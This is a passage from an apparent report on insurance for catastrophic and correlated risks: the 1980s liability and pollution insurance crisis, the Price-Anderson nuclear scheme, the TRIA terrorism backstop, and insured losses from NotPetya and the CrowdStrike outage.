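Insurers gave up pollution cover before they had paid much in pollution claims. The 76 insurers that answered GAO's questionnaire closed 382 pollution claims with a payment in 1985, and the 200 for which they gave costs averaged $33,040. But fifty of the insurers had about 11,900 claims still open. GAO's *Superfund Pollution Claims* (1992) found that ten insurers paid about $11 million on Superfund claims from 1982 to 1986, and thirteen paid about $144 million over the next five years. The insurers were right that claims would grow, although $144 million was small compared with their asbestos costs.

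By 1987 more than 100,000 companies were producing or handling hazardous substances, and GAO found only one insurer, AIG, actively selling pollution cover, with a limit of $12.5 million a year under one policy. AIG officials said they had approved about 2,000 applicants in the previous year but only about 400 bought, perhaps because of the price or the narrow terms. Other insurers sold small amounts to existing customers as a favor. Only two reinsurers would openly take any of the risk.

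The insurance crisis caused a problem for regulators, because federal rules required hazardous waste sites to show that they could pay for damage. Until 1984, about two-thirds of land disposal facilities did so with insurance. By 1986, most instead passed a test of their own finances, according to GAO's *The Cost and Availability of Pollution Insurance*. The test kept the sites open, but a company that passed it may no longer have the money when a slow leak is discovered.

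### What buyers paid and lost

Accounts of the wider crisis differ considerably depending on who gives them. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) surveyed large organizations and small businesses about their policies for 1985 and 1986. The table gives the large organizations' answers. Excess cover pays once the first, or primary, policy reaches its limit.

| Type of cover | Median premium increase, 1985 to 1986 | Needed it but could not find it, 1985 | Needed it but could not find it, 1986 |
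|---|---|---|---|
| Primary general liability | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Primary commercial auto | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Primary directors' and officers' liability | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| Excess general liability | 214% | 3% | 3% |
| Primary pollution liability | not available | 32% | 55% |

Excess cover is especially sensitive to growing awards. If a primary policy pays the first $1 million and all awards rise by half, an award of $1.2 million becomes $1.8 million, and the excess insurer's share rises from $200,000 to $800,000.

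Even so, liability insurance cost large organizations only 0.6% of their revenue or budget in 1986, up from 0.3%. Small businesses reported a median increase of 14% for general liability. For most companies, then, the crisis increased a small expense. But only 54% of the large organizations and 30% of the small businesses answered GAO's survey, and GAO acknowledged that its sample would have missed particular groups in serious trouble.

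According to Abraham, nurse-midwives, day-care centers and bars in some states could not buy liability insurance at any price for months during 1986. One birth center closed after serving 398 families in four years. In New Jersey, day-care centers reported premium increases of 166%, 342% and 540%.

Towns and counties had similar trouble. Time's *Sorry, Your Policy Is Canceled* reported that the city of Hartford, home to many insurance companies, had its cover cut from $31 million to $4 million while its premiums rose 20%. Blue Island, Illinois, rejected a 30% property tax increase that would have paid for insurance, and planned to go without. Five Missouri counties closed their jails for several weeks, sending some prisoners elsewhere and releasing minor offenders, until the sheriffs set up their own fund. An Indiana asbestos-removal company that had never been sued went from paying $9,361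 a year to at least $460,000 for a $500,000 policy, which it needed because customers would not hire it without proof of insurance.

Manufacturers could usually still buy cover, but not enough of it. GAO found that the share of large organizations satisfied with their excess product liability cover fell from 86% to 60% in a year. Several states set up programs to match buyers with willing insurers. In Illinois, about 43% of applicants eventually received an offer, and more than a third of those offers took three to eleven months.

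### Four explanations

Insurers can sell coverage only in proportion to their capital. When interest rates were high, from about 1978 to 1983, they competed for premiums to invest and accepted losses on the insurance itself. Those losses grew from $1.7 billion in 1980 to $19.4 billion in 1984, according to the GAO. Then interest rates fell, and European reinsurers cut back their American business in late 1984. Lloyd's of London was among them, according to a report in the Alaska Legislature's files.

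In the economist Ralph Winter's theory of such cycles, an industry that has lost money sells less cover at higher prices until its profits restore its capital, because new capital is expensive to raise quickly. This explains why cover tightened in so many unrelated lines at once and why the squeeze ended so soon. *Limits grow, rates dip in competitive market* (Collins, 1988) reported that insurers were offering up to $150 million of excess liability cover by the last weeks of 1987. Falling interest rates alone cannot account for the price increases. Abraham estimated that they justified a rise of at most 50%, even for liabilities that take six to eight years to settle.

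In 1987 George Priest, a law professor at Yale, blamed the crisis on expanding tort law. Courts had made companies responsible for more and more injuries, and he argued that this widened the differences between the riskiest and safest members of an insurance pool, until adverse selection drove out the safer ones and some pools collapsed. Liability was in fact growing, and Abraham reports that payments on liability claims other than those for car accidents had risen 17% a year since 1981, against 7% for consumer prices. An insurer that held its premiums level for four years while claims grew at that rate would need an 87% increase to catch up.

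But the law had been expanding for about two decades, and the crisis arrived within a year. GAO also found no significant increase in self-insurance or captives (insurers owned by the businesses they cover) among large organizations between 1985 and 1986, although Priest's theory predicts that the safer ones would leave commercial insurers. Forty-one states restricted injury suits in some way between 1985 and 1987. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, argues that these laws did not bring premiums down. Their failure to do so would be only weak evidence against Priest, because such laws mostly affect later injuries.

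Abraham thought the law's unpredictability mattered more than its growth. Some courts had held manufacturers liable for failing to warn of dangers nobody could have known about, and others had awarded the cost of medical checkups to people who were not yet ill. He argued that insurers added a charge for surprises they could not estimate, a form of the parameter risk described earlier. He conceded that nobody could confirm this without "psychoanalyzing" the people who set the rates.

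The insurance industry reported that its after-tax income rose from $1.9 billion in 1985 to $12.7 billion in 1986. If a shortage of capital had been the main problem everywhere, pollution cover should have returned with other cover, but in 1987 GAO still found only one active seller. The capital cycle probably explains the timing of the crisis, while unpredictable liability better explains why pollution cover remained scarce after it ended.

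The last explanation is collusion. California and other states sued in 1988, accusing Hartford Fire, Aetna, Cigna and Allstate of conspiring in 1984 to replace occurrence policies with claims-made ones and to reduce pollution cover. The states alleged that the companies had persuaded reinsurers to threaten firms that sold broader cover (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Federal antitrust law exempts much of the insurance business but not boycotts. In June 1993 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4, upholding part of the lower court's decision, rejecting part and sending the case back (Ballotpedia, *Hartford Fire Insurance Co., et al. v. California et al*). Under the majority's definition, merely agreeing on the terms insurers will offer is not a boycott, but refusing customers unrelated business to force those terms on them can be.

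The companies settled in 1994 for $36 million and agreed to give up control of the trade organization that helped set standards for general liability insurance (Los Angeles Times, 1994). No court decided whether the allegations were true. Abraham had argued that a cartel would be unlikely to refuse to sell its product at any price. That answers a charge of price-fixing, but the states' case was about policy terms. An insurer that stops covering slow pollution alone may lose customers to its rivals, so insurers who fear the risk gain by dropping the coverage together. But an agreement about terms would not explain why car insurance for businesses rose by 43%.

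### New insurers, pools and a public fund

Large companies solved their own problem fastest, by founding insurers. In August 1985, less than a year after the reinsurers pulled back, 34 companies launched ACE, a Bermuda insurer for large liability claims and claims against directors. Its sponsors were also its customers, according to RG Magazines. A year later the broker Marsh & McLennan brought together 68 companies to found a second insurer, XL, according to AXA XL's *From Crisis to Catalyst*. Both insurers later became public companies. Customers who own their insurer do not have to agree with it on the right price beforehand, because any overcharge belongs to them. But they need capital to invest, which day-care centers and midwives did not have.

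Smaller buyers pooled their risks. By March 1986 state municipal leagues were running insurance pools in 23 states, according to the Alaska Municipal League's *Legislation Addressing Insurance Pooling* (1986). A 1981 federal law had let manufacturers form groups to insure their product liability without obeying every state's separate insurance rules. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 extended this to nearly all business liability, and within a year owners of underground fuel tanks were forming a group.

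Congress handled vaccine injuries differently, creating a compensation program for them in 1986. Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had grown from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The program is funded by a tax on each dose and pays injured people without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. They must apply to it before they can sue the manufacturer. It began taking claims in October 1988, about four years after the insurance shortage began.

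Pollution cover took more than a decade to recover and returned mostly as a separate product. Rough Notes' *Environmental Liability Markets Expand* (1997) described a specialist market that was still growing slowly as new insurers entered and offered broader terms. In the meantime, EPA had several times postponed its rule requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay for leaks, to give state funds and insurers time to develop the cover.

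## Nuclear power and terrorism, two risks that governments agreed to share

Congress mostly waited for pollution cover to return by itself, but it acted sooner on nuclear power and terrorism. The federal government took on part of each risk so that private insurers would sell cover for the rest. Congress passed the nuclear law in 1957, a few months before the country's first full-scale commercial plant opened, and the terrorism law in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks of September 11.

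### Why insurers stopped at $60 million

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. Utilities that wanted to build them asked for liability insurance, but insurers had no past losses to price it from because no commercial plant had yet run. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the government that a severe accident near a city might, in the worst case, kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The scientists thought such an accident very unlikely, but nobody could say what its probability was.

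Nuclear risk failed two of Berliner's criteria because the maximum loss was too large and there were too few past losses to learn from. Even if insurers had agreed on the odds of an accident, the capital needed to cover the maximum loss would have made insurance expensive. Suppose ten plants each had a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $7 billion accident. The expected loss would be $70,000 a year per plant. But an insurer would need $7 billion of capital to be sure it could pay for one accident, and at the 8% return used earlier, each plant's share of the cost of that capital would be $56 million a year.

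Insurers responded by forming pools in which each member took a share of every nuclear policy, and together they offered $60 million per plant. They also excluded nuclear accidents from their ordinary policies, so each member knew the most it could lose on liability at any one plant. Otherwise, an insurer with a small share of a plant's policy might also have owed money through every contractor and equipment maker it covered. Today's pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), still designs its policy to fit that exclusion, which is why the trucking company's 2016 policy excluded nuclear energy.

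Sixty million dollars was less than 1% of Brookhaven's worst case, and the companies that made reactors did not want to risk the rest. The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the private cover, and the Act limited everyone's total liability for one accident to the sum of the two, $560 million. The regulator's own summary, the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, credits that ceiling with encouraging private investment in nuclear power. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

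### Who pays after a reactor accident

The government has since withdrawn from the arrangement for large reactors. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's $500 million with a promise from reactor owners to pay for one another's accidents, and the replacement was complete by 1982.

The private layer comes first. The law requires each large reactor to carry "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" from private insurers, as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*, so the requirement rises when insurers offer more. It was once $375 million and has been $500 million since January 2024. Reactors on the same site share one policy, and ANI's limit applies to the lifetime of the policy, not to each year. The $60 million that private insurers offered in 1957, before any plant had run, would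 be about $670 million in 2024 money, so they cover no more in real terms after nearly seventy years of operating experience.

Above $500 million, owners pay an equal share of the remaining damage for each reactor of at least 100 megawatts, whoever caused the damage. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the current maximum at about $158 million per reactor. The NRC counts 95 participating reactors, for a total of about $15 billion. If a court finds that damage may exceed both layers, owners can owe up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor. Beyond that, the law requires Congress to consider whether victims need more help, but sets no amount.

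| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | Each of 95 reactors owes | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | nothing |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $13.7 billion |

Retrospective premiums avoid most of the cost of capital that makes correlated losses expensive to insure. If insurers had to hold $15 billion in reserve, an 8% return on it would cost $1.2 billion a year, or nearly $13 million per reactor. Reactor owners instead hold no reserve for this purpose and accept a liability they will probably never have to pay.

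The weakness is that owners may be short of money when an accident happens. They pay in annual installments, as the American Nuclear Society notes, and the rules currently limit these to about $24.7 million per reactor. Collecting the full $158 million would take seven years, and a company with twenty reactors would owe almost $500 million in each of the first six. A severe accident might also lead regulators to close similar plants, so American owners could face their largest bills just as their plants stopped earning money. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012.

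The fund also shrinks each time a reactor retires, although the damage a remaining reactor could do stays the same. The Congressional Research Service (2018) put the most each reactor could owe at $127.3 million, including the surcharge, and the total available at about $13.4 billion, which implies about 102 reactors. That is seven more than today, and at today's rate those seven would add $1.1 billion.

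### Claims for cancer, and Three Mile Island

Price-Anderson is unusual in making some provision for latent harm. After a severe release that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies involved must give up most of their legal defenses. Victims do not have to show that anyone was careless, and they can sue up to three years after learning of their injury and its cause, so someone diagnosed with cancer 25 years after the accident can still sue. Once payments seem likely to pass 15% of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the rest that reserves some for illnesses not yet discovered. Asbestos trusts have often struggled to reserve money for future illnesses once the harm had already happened.

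Victims must still prove that the radiation caused their illness. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the building. Insurers had $140 million of cover available and advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. In all they paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and other reactor owners paid nothing. Price-Anderson did not cover the nearly $1 billion cost of cleaning up the plant, because it covers only harm to the public.

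The NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver never applied. About 2,000 people sued over cancers and other illnesses. Federal courts rejected the plaintiffs' scientific evidence that they had received doses high enough to cause disease, and the last case ended more than twenty years after the accident. Most studies have found little or no health effect, so the courts may well have been right. But the cases show how much a victim would still have to prove. A cancer caused by radiation looks the same as any other, so the diagnosis doesn't identify the cause, as a diagnosis of asbestosis largely does.

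### Inspectors with money at stake

An insurer that might owe $500 million has a reason to inspect the plant. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that ANI regularly sends specialist engineers to inspect reactors and shares its reports and recommendations with the owners. Insurers in competitive markets often hold back from such work because rivals can copy their safety advice and customers who dislike it can switch insurers. Reactor owners cannot switch, because the law requires them to buy this cover and ANI has a monopoly on it.

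The utilities also have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Like ANI, INPO inspects plants. It also collects and spreads good practice. Utilities must belong to it to join the mutual that insures much of their property. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored warnings and INPO took the unusual step of sending those warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

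It is difficult to say how much of the industry's later safety record is due to insurance. The NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and its power to close a plant gives INPO's warnings more weight. Even without a retrospective premium, owners would fear an accident at a competitor's plant because it could turn the public against all of them, so the $158 million premium probably strengthens an existing motive.

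### What the liability cap is worth to the industry

Critics regard the cap as a hidden subsidy, since the industry does not pay to insure damage above it. Estimates of the subsidy's value vary widely. In 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. For today's 94 operating reactors, these estimates imply a total of between $56 million and $2 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation. Per kilowatt-hour, the lowest estimate would be less than a hundredth of a cent and the highest about a quarter of a cent.

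The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that no American plant has had. Suppose an accident that does $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion of it above the cap, happens once in a million reactor-years. The subsidy is then worth $84,000 per reactor-year. If such accidents happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, it is worth $8.4 million. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which would support the higher figure. The estimate should be lower for American plants, because they have containment buildings of a kind Chernobyl lacked and few of them face a tsunami, but two accidents are too few to show how much lower.

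Supporters of the cap argue that a company's assets limit what victims can collect anyway. If a utility worth $10 billion caused $30 billion of damage with no cap and no pool, it would go bankrupt and its victims would share at most $10 billion. Under Price-Anderson they would share $16 billion, whatever the owner is worth. This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could require every owner to contribute and still hold the responsible company liable for the rest. Japan leaves its operators' liability unlimited, but Fukushima's owner could not pay, and the government set up a new body to lend it the money. Japan has estimated compensation alone at about ¥9.2 trillion (some $65 billion), about four times what Price-Anderson would provide.

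In 1978 the US Supreme Court upheld the cap, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages from an accident exceeded it. Congress last extended the Act in 2024, by forty years to the end of 2065.

### After September 11

Terrorism was easy to insure until 2001. According to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026), ordinary commercial policies covered it either by naming it or by not mentioning it. Insurers rarely charged extra for either. Cover that exists only because the wording neither includes nor excludes a risk is called silent cover.

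The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $45 billion, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The same attacks led to claims on property, business interruption, aviation, workers' compensation and life insurance, so insurers that sold several of these lines had spread their risks less than they had thought.

Reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks and were the first to withdraw. Many of their contracts ended on December 31, and they did not need state regulators to approve new wording, so they could exclude terrorism from January. Insurers that sold policies to the public did need approval, which left them covering terrorism without reinsurance. By early 2002 most states had let them exclude it. They could not exclude it from workers' compensation, the compulsory insurance for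 injuries at work, so an insurer that covered thousands of employees in one skyscraper had to carry that risk or drop the customer.

Terrorism is also hard to predict from past attacks, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defenses improve. The losses are correlated too, because attackers prefer places where many people and much property are close together. The committee reports that premiums rose sharply where cover was still available, and that new construction suffered most, along with employers whose workers were concentrated in cities such as New York, Atlanta and San Francisco. Lenders usually will not finance a skyscraper that its owner cannot insure.

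### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers and gives the insurers free federal reinsurance in return. Customers may decline the cover, except in workers' compensation. Congress meant the program to be temporary.

The government shares the cost of an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General. The act must be violent or dangerous, be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government, and cause more than $5 million in insured losses. Acts that are part of a war declared by Congress don't qualify, except for workers' compensation. No court can review the certification decision. Even after certification, the government pays only if the industry's certified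 losses for the year exceed $200 million, the program trigger.

Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the program covers. It then pays 20% of its losses above the deductible, and the government pays the other 80%. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and a $700 million certified loss therefore pays the $200 million deductible plus $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government pays $400 million. Because the deductible rises with premiums, a large insurer can pay far more of the same loss than a small one.

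| Insurer's premiums in the previous year | Deductible | Insurer pays in total | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $40 million | $172 million | $528 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $700 million | nothing |

The small insurer still loses almost a year's premiums, but without the program it would probably have failed or refused to cover the customer. The largest insurers would receive federal money only after a disaster on the scale of September 11.

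If insurers' own share of the year's losses stays below a set amount, the government must recover 140% of what it pays by adding a surcharge to commercial policies across the country. The set amount is the three-year average of the whole industry's yearly deductibles, currently about $60 billion. In the example, policyholders would eventually pay the Treasury $560 million for the $400 million it advanced, which is less than a fifth of one percent of the $327 billion of premiums in the program's lines in 2025. For most attacks, then, the government's payment works as a loan. The compulsory part of the recovery shrinks as insurers' own share approaches $60 billion, and above that amount the Treasury may choose whether to recover anything.

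The program covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year, counting both the government's payments and the insurers' own. Insurers that have paid their deductibles owe nothing above that cap. If certified attacks caused $150 billion of insured losses in a year, policyholders would receive on average about 67 cents per dollar, and the law does not guarantee them the rest.

Over time Congress has moved more of the cost to insurers. The 2003 rules set the deductible at 7% and the federal share at 90%, so the insurer with $1 billion of premiums would have paid $133 million of its $700 million loss, compared with $300 million today. In January 2026 Representative John Rose of Tennessee proposed going further, with a 70% federal share and a $250 million trigger. He also wanted a study of charging insurers a fee. The House Financial Services Committee rejected his amendment 49 to 2.

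### A program that has never paid

Treasury has never certified an attack. It never formally ruled on the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and the uncertainty mattered to policyholders. A company that bought terrorism cover wants certification so that its insurer has federal help. A company that declined it may prefer that Treasury not certify the attack, because such policies often exclude only certified acts, as the trucker's did, and might cover an uncertified attack like any other fire or explosion. The House bill to renew the program would give the Secretary 90 days to decide after announcing a review, and missing the deadline would rule out certification.

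Most businesses buy terrorism cover. *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives estimates of 60% to 80%, depending on the measure. In workers' compensation the rate is effectively 100%, according to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. Insurers make no separate charge for 30% to 35% of terrorism cover, but they still collected $73.2 billion for it between 2003 and 2025, about $3.2 billion a year.

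That total would have covered losses as large as those of September 11 with about $28 billion left over, and none of it has gone to a certified claim. But insurers have not kept the money in a fund. They spent some on expenses and taxes, and some went to shareholders or into general reserves. The price is also low partly because the backstop covers the worst of the risk, and insurers charge only for the part they carry. Nobody can tell from these figures whether the industry still needs help or what the market would charge without the backstop.

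The terrorism insurance program lapsed once, between the last day of 2014 and January 12, 2015. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office, describes how exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, leaving terrorism cover effectively unavailable. The senator was arguing for renewal. The lapse shows that insurers had prepared to withdraw cover immediately, but it lasted under two weeks and everyone expected Congress to act, so it cannot show what insurers would do after a year.

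Congress renewed the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and it now expires on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The House bill would also double the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 without opposition on September 28, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026), but the two texts differ. The House plans to take up the Senate's version on Tuesday, December 8, according to Newsroom America's *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban* (2026). If the House passes it unchanged, it will need only the President's signature.

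Britain chose to charge for terrorism cover in advance. After an IRA bomb devastated part of the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain, and in 1993 the insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer. Its members pass on the terrorism premiums they collect, pay a fixed amount of each loss themselves, and claim the rest from the pool. The Treasury charges the pool for a guarantee to lend it any money it lacks to pay claims. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, has built up a fund of about £7 billion, and has never needed the guarantee. Its record is better evidence than TRIA's because it has had to pay for real attacks, although none since 1993 has cost nearly as much as September 11.

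### An event, a list of payers and a ceiling

| | Price-Anderson (1957) | TRIA (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Accident at a licensed reactor | Attack that the Treasury Secretary certifies |
| Pays first | Private pool, up to $500 million per site | Each insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums |
| Pays next | All large reactors, afterwards | Government 80%, insurer 20% |
| Ceiling | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion per year |
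| Above the ceiling | Congress decides | Policyholders bear it |
| Paid so far | About $71 million for the worst accident | Nothing |
| Expires | End of 2065 | End of 2027 |

Both schemes need an event that officials can identify, because losses must be tied to that event before anyone can add them up, apply a deductible or bill the other reactor operators. A reactor accident has a place and a date, and usually a measurable release. Terrorism has no such natural boundary, so Congress gave one official the power to decide what counts and barred appeals.

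Governments also need to know who will pay. The NRC can list the 95 reactors, and the Treasury can find every commercial policyholder through its insurer. Neither could have raised money after a disaster if it first had to decide who belonged to the industry. Both groups also have some reason to accept the bill, since without the arrangement reactor owners could not operate and property developers could not borrow.

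The ceiling turns an unknown risk into one that insurers can compare with their capital. It does not reduce the damage, and any loss above it falls on victims, policyholders or a future Congress. Asbestos met none of these conditions, and the bills for a national asbestos fund failed over questions that Price-Anderson had settled in advance. CSIS and Trout both want to adapt Price-Anderson to AI, where a faulty model may have no accident site and thousands of companies may be using it.

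## NotPetya, CrowdStrike and one software fault across many companies

A software fault reaches companies through products they share, and their insurers may not know who uses which product. A reactor accident, by contrast, happens at a known site, and Congress can appoint an official to certify a terrorist attack. In June 2017, in one of the two best-documented software cases, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies in at least 64 countries. In the other, in July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, stopped millions of Windows computers. Both arrived in automatic updates from suppliers the victims trusted, and insurers paid less than half of the cost each time.

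### How NotPetya reached the property insurers

Companies in Ukraine use a program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. By April 2017 hackers had broken into the firm that made it and taken control of the system that sent out its updates. A server in the Ukrainian office of Merck, the American drug company, checked for updates automatically and installed the hackers' version. On June 27 the hackers released NotPetya, which encrypted the data on each computer it reached and displayed a ransom demand. It infected about 10,000 Merck computers within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023).

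The Carnegie Endowment (2020), which attributes NotPetya to the Russian government, puts total losses at about $10 billion. Insurers bore just under $3.3 billion of this, according to Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*, which relies on PCS, a service that estimates insured losses from catastrophes. About 90% of the insured loss fell under silent cover, mostly in property policies. Merck accounted for roughly $2 billion and three other companies together for about $1 billion.

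Insurers' losses therefore depended more on who the victims were than on how many there were. WannaCry, another malware outbreak that year, did about $4 billion of damage but cost insurers only $50 million to $60 million, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya’s Tail Be Growing?*. NotPetya hit large manufacturers whose property policies paid for lost production. It also hit the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, and Verisk found neither had cyber insurance. FedEx lost about $1 billion.

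PCS counts $1.75 billion of Merck's property cover as silent, which is slightly misleading. The policies expressly covered the corruption of computer data, and lost business if a malicious act stopped Merck's computers. The insurers probably had not priced in one piece of malware causing this damage to several large customers on the same morning.

### Why the war exclusion failed

Merck had bought 26 property policies, which together would pay up to $1.75 billion once its losses passed $150 million. In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. A security firm the insurers hired concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia had very likely launched the attack. Many of the insurers settled as the case went on, and the remaining eight disputed about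 $700 million.

Those eight insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covers any act that shows ill will or a desire to harm, as long as a government is behind it. In May 2023 the appeals court ruled for Merck. Under New Jersey law an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and judges read exclusions narrowly, so the insurers could not rely on the broadest dictionary meaning of "hostile". The court held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers did not qualify.

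Earlier cases supported this reading. When a German submarine sank the *Lusitania* in the First World War, the New York courts held that a passenger's death was due to war. But a federal court refused to apply a war exclusion when two armed men hijacked a Pan American plane that was later blown up in the Middle East. The trial judge in Merck's case also said that insurers knew about cyberattacks by governments and had left the wording almost unchanged for years.

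The insurers' argument about the exclusion's purpose was better than their argument about its wording. In an earlier case over the herbicide Agent Orange, the same New Jersey court had explained that war exclusions exist because insurers cannot evaluate the risks of war. The risk from malware that a government builds and that then spreads to 64 countries is about as hard to evaluate. But an insurer can exclude such malware by naming it in the policy, and these insurers had not done so.

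The court never decided whether Russia launched the attack, because the exclusion would not have applied whoever was responsible. It also declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but the last insurers settled just before the argument in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The terms are confidential.

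Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies, had claimed more than $100 million from Zurich for damage to 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mondelez's policy contained nearly the same exclusion. The companies settled on October 27, 2022, the day they expected their two-week trial to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). Neither case produced a ruling from a state's highest court, so insurers that wanted certainty had to rewrite their policies.

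### Lloyd's rewrites the policies

In July 2019 Lloyd's (2019) required every policy sold in its market either to cover cyber losses expressly or to exclude them. The rule applied to property damage policies from January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability policies and reinsurance contracts over the next two years. The rule applied to losses from accidents as well as attacks. Where local law prevented an insurer from changing its wording, the insurer had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when adding up its possible losses.

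The rule left the choice between the two options to insurers. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* (November 2019) offered model wording for both. A customer whose insurer chose the exclusion had to buy separate cyber cover or go without.

In August 2022 Lloyd's introduced a rule for those separate cyber policies because it was worried about state-backed attacks. A government trying to disable another country could cause losses everywhere at once. Lloyd's updated the rule in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), which sorted the exclusions insurers were using into seven types. The five main ones are below. The other two are a variant of types 2 and 3 and a set of temporary exemptions.

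| Type | State-backed attack that is part of a war | State-backed attack outside war that seriously impairs a country | Allowed in new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded, as are smaller attacks | Yes |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded everywhere | Yes |
| 3 | Excluded | Excluded only in the impaired country | Yes |
| 4 | Excluded only in the warring countries | Excluded only in the impaired country | Not since January 2025 |
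| 7 | No adequate exclusion | No adequate exclusion | Not since July 2024 |

Suppose NotPetya happened again and an insurer could prove that Russia was responsible. If a court treated the attack as part of Russia's war against Ukraine, types 1 to 3 would all exclude Merck's losses, even those in New Jersey. If the court thought the attack was separate from the war but had seriously impaired Ukraine, type 3 would exclude only the losses in Ukraine. Type 4 would have protected Merck's American business in both cases, but Lloyd's now allows that protection only if it is granted separately and explicitly. The insurer would still have to prove who launched the attack, which the parties in Merck's case disputed.

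Lloyd's acknowledged that state-backed attacks are not the only source of systemic risk. Two months after Lloyd's published the update, a fault in CrowdStrike's software disrupted many companies at once, with no attacker involved.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. The company had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500. The update grounded planes and closed businesses, and some companies took days to recover.

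Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) that the outage disrupted 124 Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft. The average loss per affected company was $44 million, and industry averages ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500's Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million. Digital Watch's *Financial Times*, a digest of that newspaper's reporting, gives a total loss of about $15 billion for all companies.

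Estimates of the insured loss were much smaller. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected $300 million to $1 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported, and CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. These estimates are 2% to 10% of $15 billion. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, but it took that ratio from past studies rather than measuring it in this outage. A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

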